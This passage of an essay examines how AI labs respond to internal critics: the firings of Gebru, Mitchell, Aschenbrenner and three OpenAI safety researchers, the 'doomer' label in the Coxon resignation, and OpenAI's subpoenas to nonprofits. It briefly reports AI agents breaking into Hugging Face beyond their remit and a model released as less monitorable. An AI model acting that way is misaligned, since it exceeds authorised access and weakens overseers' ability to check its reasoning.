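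The conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised to review Gebru's departure. When that review ended in February, the company changed some of its procedures for departures but did not publish the findings.

Google's charge against Mitchell was more serious. It locked her account in January 2021, saying its systems had detected the transfer of thousands of files to outside accounts. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. On 19 February, Google dismissed her for several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

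Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. That explains why she might have wanted the files, but it does not answer the charge that she moved them. Anyone who suspects retaliation is likely to face the same difficulty, because proving it takes documents that usually belong to the employer. An employee who looks for that proof can give the employer grounds for a truthful charge of misconduct.

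### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, the long-term safety group led by Sutskever and Leike. He says he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company could not protect its most valuable secrets from foreign spies. He showed it to colleagues, then sent it to the board after what he describes as a major security incident. *OpenAI #8* quotes his claim that the personnel department then gave him an official warning for sending it to the board. He says the department also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

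OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. They relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what either man had leaked.

Aschenbrenner answered that he had sent three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared such documents. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had announced the superalignment team in July 2023 with a public four-year goal, so an outsider could have guessed a similar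 date. He also admitted that he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and said the company held this against him.

According to *OpenAI #8*, the company's investigators questioned Aschenbrenner at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. None of these questions would help establish whether a document was confidential. Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. If his account is accurate, the remark is close to an admission of retaliation, but only he has described the conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

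There is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's concern about security itself, which others at OpenAI evidently shared. The same newspaper reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had told its staff but not the public. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident, and told the board, before Aschenbrenner joined. According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter told reporters that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

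OpenAI may have dismissed him mainly for the side he took in the struggle over Altman's removal, rather than for the document or the memo. Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman.

### OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that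 safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for such a slowdown in an open letter that July, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

All three wanted outside evaluators to keep their access to OpenAI and people to remain able to monitor its models. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that improved OpenAI's next model but would leave less of its "thinking" visible. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later and acknowledged that it was "less monitorable".

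Both concerns had outside support before the firings. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released Astra in that condition, and cited a public post by Korbak as the source for the company's admission. The senator also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given the auditors data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 messages that the agents had left over several weeks on an abandoned German website, so one week of data may well have been too little.

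News of the firings broke on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but it did not say what the information was. A week later the three published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, listed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied being the source of The Information's article and denied any impropriety with METR. They also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

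Each of them separately posted the reason that the company had given in private. Forlini, NPR and Chan report these reasons and the replies:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove it |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
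| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |

OpenAI publicly described all of these accusations as mishandling sensitive information, but they are very different. Reading an executive's email without a good reason would be a serious breach in almost any company. Without details of what the employee disclosed, speaking "too much" to a safety organisation is hardly an offence. Wang's reply explains why she still had access to the inbox, but does not establish whether she used it after the recruiting work had ended or, if she did, what she read.

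OpenAI defended the firings on 9 October, saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). This wording meets several of Garfinkel's conditions for a successful denunciation. Chan reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

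OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that a research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. The leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Altman had promised wider access for outside evaluators on 12 September, almost three weeks before the firings, which makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three simply for wanting such access. But a company can easily agree to recommendations, and by then OpenAI had already released Astra.

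OpenAI's public account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. The company's reply to Forlini did not link the firings to communication with METR, but Korbak says that communication was the only reason he received. Either he has misreported the conversation or OpenAI gave him one reason and the public another, and he has nothing in writing to prove which. METR presumably knows what he told it, but it declined to comment on the firings.

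### Unlocked phones and disappearing messages

*The Wall Street Journal* published a longer account of the investigation later in October. According to Free Press Journal's summary, OpenAI treated the article about Astra as a possible leak and set out to find the source. In September its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood. The company found that they had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

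This makes the company's suspicion easier to understand. OpenAI had allowed Redwood to examine records of the Hugging Face incident, but that did not entitle Redwood's staff to know the design of a new model. An employee who sets work messages to delete automatically also leaves the employer no record of them. But many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, and the deletion also hurts the three researchers, who can no longer use the messages to show that they disclosed nothing confidential.

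The inquiry began as a search for a journalist's source, but OpenAI's statements about its outcome concerned the handling of information in general. Investigators sometimes look for one offence and find another in good faith. It would still matter how many other employees knew about Astra's design and whether the security team also asked to see their phones. If the team inspected only the phones of people who had campaigned for more openness, it could have found real breaches the same way the company did in the example of 1,000 employees.

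On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. A company does not have to answer such a letter. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left two employees' warnings about poor monitoring out of its reply to an earlier letter, so even a prompt answer might be incomplete.

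The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". That description does not fit well with the researchers' defence, which is that they did authorised work with outside evaluators and disclosed nothing confidential. If OpenAI is right that they gave Greenblatt design details, and they did so because Astra worried them, they would be closer to whistleblowers in Near and Miceli's sense, but also more likely to have broken the rule.

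### Telling enforcement from pretext

A charge of misconduct is a pretext if the company uses it to hide its real reason for firing someone. One test is whether the company would have fired a person who did the same thing but had never complained. The American labour board has used much the same test since 1980 when employers dismiss people active in a union.

Arbitrators in American labour disputes have an older checklist. In the 1966 Enterprise Wire case, the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty asked whether the employer had warned staff about the rule, investigated fairly before punishing anyone, treated other offenders the same way, and chosen a penalty that suited the offence. AI researchers seldom have a union contract that entitles them to arbitration, but outsiders can ask most of these questions about any dismissal. The timing of the dismissal is another common test.

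| | Timing | Treatment of similar breaches | Clarity of the rule | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | A day after her group email, and within weeks of the dispute over the paper | Le Roux and Fitzgerald said that Google did not normally enforce the review rule in this way | Staff knew that papers needed review, but Google had changed the process that year | Google |
| Mitchell | Google locked her account about seven weeks after Gebru left | Google dismissed other people for security breaches | Clear, if she moved the files that Google described | Google |
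| Aschenbrenner | A warning soon after the memo reached the board, and dismissal months later | OpenAI also fired Izmailov, but Aschenbrenner says that colleagues often shared similar documents | Disputed | OpenAI |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni | A month after the article on Astra, and three weeks after a senator cited Korbak's post | Unknown | "Clear policies" according to OpenAI, but Korbak says that talking to METR was his job | OpenAI's security team |

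The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. Worried employees talk to more people and collect more documents than contented ones, so dissent and rule-breaking tend to happen together. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* that the timing of a dismissal suggests retaliation only if it comes very soon after the complaint. It added that an employer need not abandon a step it was already considering just because the employee has complained. The October firings came a month after the article, which is about what one would expect from either an honest leak inquiry or retaliation. Knowing when OpenAI first suspected each of the three, and of what, would help more.

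How a company treats comparable breaches is much more informative. The statements by Le Roux and Fitzgerald count against Google because they describe how the rule it cited against Gebru was ordinarily used, although neither man could speak for every paper. In Mitchell's case the comparison favours Google, which did fire other people for this sort of offence. Cox (2021), in *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*, reported for Motherboard that Google had dismissed 36 people over security matters in 2020. Most of the allegations that year involved mishandling confidential information. However, the figure does not include employees who did something similar and kept their jobs.

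Izmailov is a possible comparison for Aschenbrenner. OpenAI also fired Izmailov over an alleged leak, and he is not known to have written to the board about security. That suggests the company punished leaks whether or not the employee had complained. But Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, and nobody outside the company knows whether the two men did the same thing.

Employees may not share confidential information, but it can be very unclear how that rule applies to a particular job. Korbak could not do his work without giving METR technical information about OpenAI's models. To judge whether he went too far, one would need to see what the company had authorised him to share, preferably in a document from before the firings. Mitchell's position is weaker on this point, because few employees would think they could send thousands of internal files to outside accounts.

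No independent investigator published findings in any of these cases. The people who run an internal inquiry answer to executives who may be the target of the criticism, though the inquiry can still be fair. OpenAI's board did hire an outside law firm to investigate after Altman's brief removal in 2023, and the company published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. A similar summary about the three researchers could explain what kind of information they mishandled without revealing any of it.

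On this evidence, Google probably enforced its review rule more strictly against Gebru than against other researchers. Whether she resigned is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one reads her offer to agree a leaving date. She had named conditions and had not yet set a date, so Google's immediate "acceptance" looks more like a dismissal. Mitchell may well have broken an important rule for reasons that many people would sympathise with. It is not known whether Google would have kept someone who took similar files for another purpose. Aschenbrenner's case depends mainly on a remark that only he has reported.

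The public record does not show whether OpenAI's charges against Wang, Korbak and Balesni were a pretext, and the answer may differ among them. Wang's case depends on the email system's access logs, which would show when she last opened the executive's inbox. Korbak's depends on his messages to METR, which METR and OpenAI may both still have. For Balesni, and for anyone else who wrote to Greenblatt on Signal, the most useful evidence may have been deleted automatically.

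## Answering criticism by calling the critic a pessimist or an activist

An employer that accuses a critic of misconduct has to name a rule and claim some evidence. Calling the critic a doomer, a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, requires neither, and people with no connection to the company can do it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company responded with a standard line about its strong safeguards, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The remarks about his inexperience, ideology and backers came from outsiders, including a political scientist, a developer of rival AI systems and a technology publication.

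### Why a predictable warning seems worthless

Labels such as "doomer", "cultist" and "paid activist" imply that a critic belongs to a group whose members would say the same thing whatever the facts were. A listener who believes this has a reason to ignore the critic's warning.

Arithmetic shows why this reasoning is attractive. Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to be careless or careful. An employee with no fixed views has a 30% chance of resigning in protest if the lab is careless and a 3% chance if it is careful. That resignation is ten times as likely at a careless lab, so it should raise the listener's estimate that the lab is careless from 50% to about 91%. A committed pessimist has a 90% chance of resigning at a careless lab and an 80% chance at a careful one, so the pessimist's resignation should raise the estimate only to about 53%.

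Anyone who dismisses a critic's warning as pessimism has to show that the critic would have given it whatever the evidence, and calling him a "doomer" doesn't show that. A doomer is someone who expects a catastrophe, so "he warned us because he's a doomer" adds little to "he warned us because he thinks AI is dangerous", and he may have reached that opinion by looking at the evidence.

If a pessimist would complain about a lab whether or not it was careful, the complaint alone gives no reason to think the lab was careless. But if the pessimist reports that the lab skipped a particular test, other people can check whether it did. The same reasoning applies to reassurance, since an investor who would call the lab careful either way gives listeners no reason to believe it.

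### Coxon's posts and the first replies

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he published seven posts on X. According to the Associated Press report, carried as ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. In the posts that paddo quotes, Coxon also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

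Most of this describes how people at two companies think and behave. He attributed even the most famous line, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", to the people building it.

Coxon's account had fewer than a hundred followers when he posted, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws heavily on *The Wall Street Journal*. His first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg suggested that the public was more willing to listen than in earlier years because opposition to data centres had grown sharply since February. He also raised a less flattering possibility, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it adds to the effect. This can happen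 with a true warning as easily as with a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

The first important reply came from Hubinger, inside Anthropic, who endorsed Coxon's statement 83 minutes after the thread began and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. About a day later, the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion" after only six weeks at the company. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces both posts but presents Hubinger's as though it had followed Bremmer's. Bremmer's jibe had little reach. By 15 September it had about 20,000 views, compared with 42 million for Hubinger's reply.

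Politicians and executives mostly argued about what to do. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but said a pause was impossible because China would not join it. According to the profile, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies depend on, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. President Trump said a capable president was enough of a guardrail, and China dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

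Comments on Coxon himself grew more elaborate over time. Bremmer's single sentence came within two days, an essay on Coxon's funding and friends within a week, and a report about a public relations firm after sixteen days.

### Replies to what Coxon wrote

People could disagree with Coxon without discussing his character. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) considered human extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, although he took the risk of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He focused on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI until progress runs out of control. He argued that people and computing budgets would still limit the pace, and that models with superhuman ability in mathematics and programming remain weak at intuition and creativity. Readers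 can test these claims against the record of AI research without knowing anything about Coxon.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) objected mainly to how others repeated Coxon's warning. Coxon had written "could", and some people turned this into a date. Davila Montenegro pointed out that evidence that a system could carry out a major cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction. For extinction to follow, developers would have to deploy the dangerous system, and it would have to defeat every safeguard and then kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can also mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked.

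Another objection, made by Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, was that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. This is only partly fair, since Coxon suggested a temporary ban in his sixth post but didn't explain how it would work.

Several critics combined an argument with a label. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called Coxon "a card-carrying member" of the doomer party. He also argued that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could testify to what people there commonly thought, but that his work on pretraining gave him no special knowledge of whether a hostile machine could defeat humanity in a war. Marcus added that neither Coxon nor the better-known writers on the subject had explained convincingly how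 a superintelligent system with bad motives would manage to kill everyone.

The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) put Coxon in a line of failed prophets with Paul Ehrlich, who in 1970 predicted mass starvation, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. It grouped them as a "cult", although they share neither a theory nor a subject. It is reasonable to argue that a new prediction of imminent catastrophe should start with a low probability, because most earlier ones have failed. But Ehrlich was wrong because farmers grew far more food than he expected, which has no bearing on whether engineers can control an AI system.

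Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, promised to address Coxon's statements directly, but first told readers that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". The joke implies that working at a lab distorts people's judgement. Lambert made the same suggestion more politely, writing that employees of the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and that anyone living in those surroundings would come to see technical progress differently.

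This is a structural explanation of Coxon's opinions, but it still discredits him. It would also discredit the optimists who work in the same building. Lambert accepted this, since his complaint was about lab employees in general.

### Replies about Coxon himself

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes the fullest case against taking Coxon at face value. Ben Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a project to build AGI outside the large labs. He accepted that Coxon was sincere and technically skilled, but disputed the press's story of a programmer who looked up from his work one day and was horrified by it. In Goertzel's version, a committed effective altruist took jobs at the labs and later, with help from his movement, chose the moment to "shoot his public shot."

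Goertzel's evidence was that Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that reportedly took money from two EA funds, and had received a scholarship from a foundation close to EA. Goertzel also cited 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that for years told talented young people to join AI labs and change them from within.

The essay is right that Coxon's worries came first. According to the profile, he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of a rogue AI, while at school. After university he joined London's rationalists, a community devoted to rigorous reasoning where such worries are common. The idea of a planned infiltration has much less support. At OpenAI, Coxon took a job making models more capable. He noticed safety staff leaving but was not alarmed, and he assumed that governments would slow the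 technology down if they had to. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher". Somebody with no plan would have behaved this way, though a patient infiltrator could have too.

Living at Newspeak House is also a poor predictor of who will attack a lab. Logan Graham, who lived there too, now runs Anthropic's testing for national security risks. Coxon's scholarship doesn't explain his criticism well either. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded the foundation behind it, was an early investor in Anthropic, as Goertzel himself pointed out, so attacking the company was unlikely to serve Moskovitz's interests.

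On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires summarised its own report in a post on X, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told the publication that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

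If the firm began working for Coxon only after his post spread, his earlier denial may have been true when he made it. If the firm was already booking interviews for him by then, he misled people. The claim about Soares suggests that somebody at DEY. knew the date beforehand, but the firm could have learned it from Soares. Knowing when Coxon and the firm first dealt with each other would settle most of this.

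Marcus, who thought Coxon wrong about extinction, still objected to what he saw as an attempt to assassinate his character. He blamed people who were "apparently on the right", and suspected that some of the errors about Coxon's career came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. The main claims about his biography vary a great deal in quality:

| Claim about Coxon | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He had worked at Anthropic for six weeks | Probably too short. The profile says he moved in May, which makes about four months, while paddo cites a report that he moved in July, which makes about two |
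| He was an entry-level employee | False. Marcus notes that he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI |
| He feared AI before he joined a lab | True, according to the profile |
| A foundation close to EA gave him $20,159 in 2022 | Plausible. The Capital Research Center took the figure from the foundation's filings, but Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public |
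| He was a Democratic operative | Marcus found no real evidence for this |
| He arranged publicity in advance | True. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post |
| A public relations firm booked his interviews | Pirate Wires relies on unnamed sources |

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". This is accurate, but a reader could easily overestimate how long he had spent at the company he was leaving.

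Lichtenberg described Benton, who also backed Coxon's account, as an Anthropic safety researcher, but according to the profile, Benton had left in August with a public warning of his own. It also reports that he and Coxon had once been teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If so, Benton risked less by agreeing than a current employee would have, and he was less independent of Coxon than he appeared. Hubinger's endorsement does not have this problem.

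### When a critic's background is worth knowing

People who ask about a critic's friends and funding are not always trying to avoid the argument. Many readers believed that Coxon had seen something as an insider that changed his mind. A change of mind suggests that the evidence was strong enough to overcome the person's earlier view. But Coxon had already worried about AI for about a decade, so his resignation is weaker evidence of this than the simplest version of the story implied.

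But he told *The Wall Street Journal* that learning how serious the Hugging Face break-in had been was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Before he left, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work. What he saw at the labs seems to have changed his view of how much time was left, but not his view of whether AI was dangerous.

Coordination also matters to readers because it affects how many independent opinions they are hearing. If three people share a post because each of them read it and was alarmed, a reader has three judgements to go on, but something closer to one if the author asked all three in advance. Three accounts that cover AI policy shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo, who had urged Coxon towards his decision on a walk in Berkeley, was among the first to amplify it, and Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the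 same day.

Lambert's reading was much milder than Goertzel's. He suspected that Coxon had told advocates in group chats about his plan, perhaps that morning, and had asked them to spread the word. He called this "opportunistic media coordination", considered it normal practice, and rejected the idea of a mass political campaign. He was most persuaded by the fact that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the posts to reach so many people. As paddo observed, anyone who leaves a job with a message to deliver will try to arrange some coverage, and AI companies coordinate their announcements too.

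It would be reasonable to tell readers both that Coxon had long held these views and planned the announcement with help, and that he left two months before his shares vested, as *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported. The same standard applies to his critics. Goertzel is building a competing route to AGI, and Mike Solana started Pirate Wires while he worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology. None of these facts shows that anyone's claims are false.

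Disclosure becomes less useful when people treat every link to a movement as proof of control. In *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias*, published in October, the columnist Kessler (2026) accused the EA movement of "placing journalists in newsrooms to tell us how artificial intelligence will kill us all". Readers have a right to know if a charity pays a reporter's salary. But someone who accepts Kessler's whole accusation can dismiss both the critic and any journalist who confirms the critic's claims.

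### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a letter seven months before Coxon. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford, had worked at the company for two and a half years and led its safeguards research team, according to American Bazaar, so it would be hard to attribute his letter to inexperience. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. His letter drew about a million views, less than a hundredth as many as Coxon's first post.

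He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech".

Sharma's complaint about pressure was potentially serious because Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab. But he gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong, so no colleague could confirm or deny the complaint. Coxon, by contrast, made a specific claim about what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger could confirm the same evening. Readers of Sharma's letter mostly had only Sharma himself to judge, and his plan to study poetry made it easy to treat his departure as a personal search for meaning.

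Later retellings kept little of the letter. According to the September profile of Coxon, Sharma issued his warning because Anthropic's Mythos model and others like it could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and then left to study poetry. The sentence the profile quotes from is about much more than AI. Sharma had raised a more concrete concern in a study published the week before he resigned, which found that thousands of conversations a day might be giving chatbot users a distorted view of reality.

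But the difference in specificity may not explain the difference in reach. According to Lichtenberg, Sharma wrote just as public opinion on data centres was turning, while Coxon wrote after months of growing opposition and a summer of security incidents. With only two letters to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing.

### Who counts as a doomer

The label "doomer" has become so loose that people use it for opposite sides of the same dispute. After the American elections of November 2026, in which opponents of AI companies did well, a *Politico* headline called the winners "AI doomers". The media critic Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, objected that these voters and candidates were "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Jarvis argues that the real doomers are the people running the AI companies, who claim that their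 technology could destroy humanity and conclude that they should control it.

He has good reason to object to the headline. A parent who wants limits on children's chatbots may have no opinion about extinction, and calling that parent a doomer invites readers to dismiss the worry about chatbots as exaggerated.

But in the rest of his glossary, Jarvis treats the lab leaders the way he says the press treats the industry's opponents. He calls them "cultists" and reads a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a step towards eugenics. In the post, Amodei explained how he had chosen between two health charities. Jarvis also claims that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI "destroyed with thermonuclear weapons" if people will not stop building it. Yudkowsky's actual proposal, in a 2023 essay for *TIME*, was alarming but less extreme. He argued that governments should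 be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Marcus, who shares much of Jarvis's hostility to the labs, used the word in a third way. By "Doomers" he meant Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Coxon and their allies outside company leadership, and he accused them of making the companies richer. He wrote that every time they say AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more". That claim concerns the effects of the criticism, and it could be true even if all of these critics were sincere and correct about the danger.

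### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A lawsuit can give a company a way to investigate its outside critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival AI business, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its plan to change from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in October 2025.

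On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in the evening to deliver a subpoena. Encode is a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its legal case with Elon Musk to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind all of them.

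Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had chosen to get involved in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. Several groups had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, and Kwon said this raised questions about who was paying them and whether they were coordinating.

Those were fair questions to ask in a lawsuit, and for some organisations they had an obvious basis. In 2015 Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups on NBC's list. But Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, which was also subpoenaed, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund his group either if it had asked. Instead, he said, the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.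 The Midas Project was unlikely to be a front for Musk, because five months earlier it had pointed out that his company xAI had missed a deadline for publishing its safety policy.

The breadth of the demands is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's explanation. Bank records or a sworn statement would show whether Musk paid a nonprofit, while its messages with lawmakers about a state bill would mostly show how it campaigned. But broad requests are common in American litigation, and lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. Still, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly about the demands that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

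### The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic

Four days after Calvin's post, the AI lab Anthropic faced a similar accusation. Its co-founder Jack Clark had written about his fear of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

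Regulatory capture happens when a business gets the government to write rules that benefit it, such as rules requiring paperwork that only large companies can afford. Accusing Anthropic of this presents its warnings as a way to profit from fear, which gives listeners a reason to discount anything its staff say about danger.

Anthropic's history makes such suspicions easy to spread. Besides Moskovitz, its early investors included FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was a prominent effective altruist before his conviction for fraud. But some critics call the company a cult and others call it a schemer, and they cannot both be right about the same warning, because a cult would believe the warning and a schemer would be exaggerating it for gain. Coxon wrote that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which is the opposite of exaggerating the danger. He had just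 accused the company of recklessness and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

Sacks had made a stronger argument two months earlier, in August 2025, when he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives" were wrong that one lab's AI would improve itself so fast that no rival could keep up. He used the label there too, but he was disputing a prediction that anyone could check against the state of the industry.

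The rules Anthropic has supported offer another way to test the capture charge. Amodei answered Sacks a week later in a public statement. He noted that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that sells to them. The exemption is real, so SB 53 is a poor example of a rule designed to crush small competitors. Anthropic could still benefit in subtler ways, such as by gaining a reputation for responsibility that helps it win cautious customers. Sacks would have stronger evidence if he could point to a rule that Anthropic had promoted and that burdened its smaller rivals more than Anthropic itself.

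## What money, contracts and law do to who speaks and when

In June 2024, seven people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by name. Six were former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Later critics followed much the same pattern. Leike, Sharma, Coxon and Robinson spoke out as they resigned or soon afterwards. Hubinger is unusual because he publicly backed a critic and kept his job.

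Critics of AI labs also tend to speak late and leave out details. The way labs pay their staff, the contracts they use and the gaps in the law would push almost any worried employee to do the same. An audience may still take the delay and missing details as signs of a grudge with little evidence behind it.

### How shares and contracts hold people back

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which typically vest over about four years, so someone who resigns after two years gives up roughly half of the original grant. Vesting makes resigning in protest expensive, though it isn't aimed at critics. Start-ups have used it for decades to keep people from leaving.

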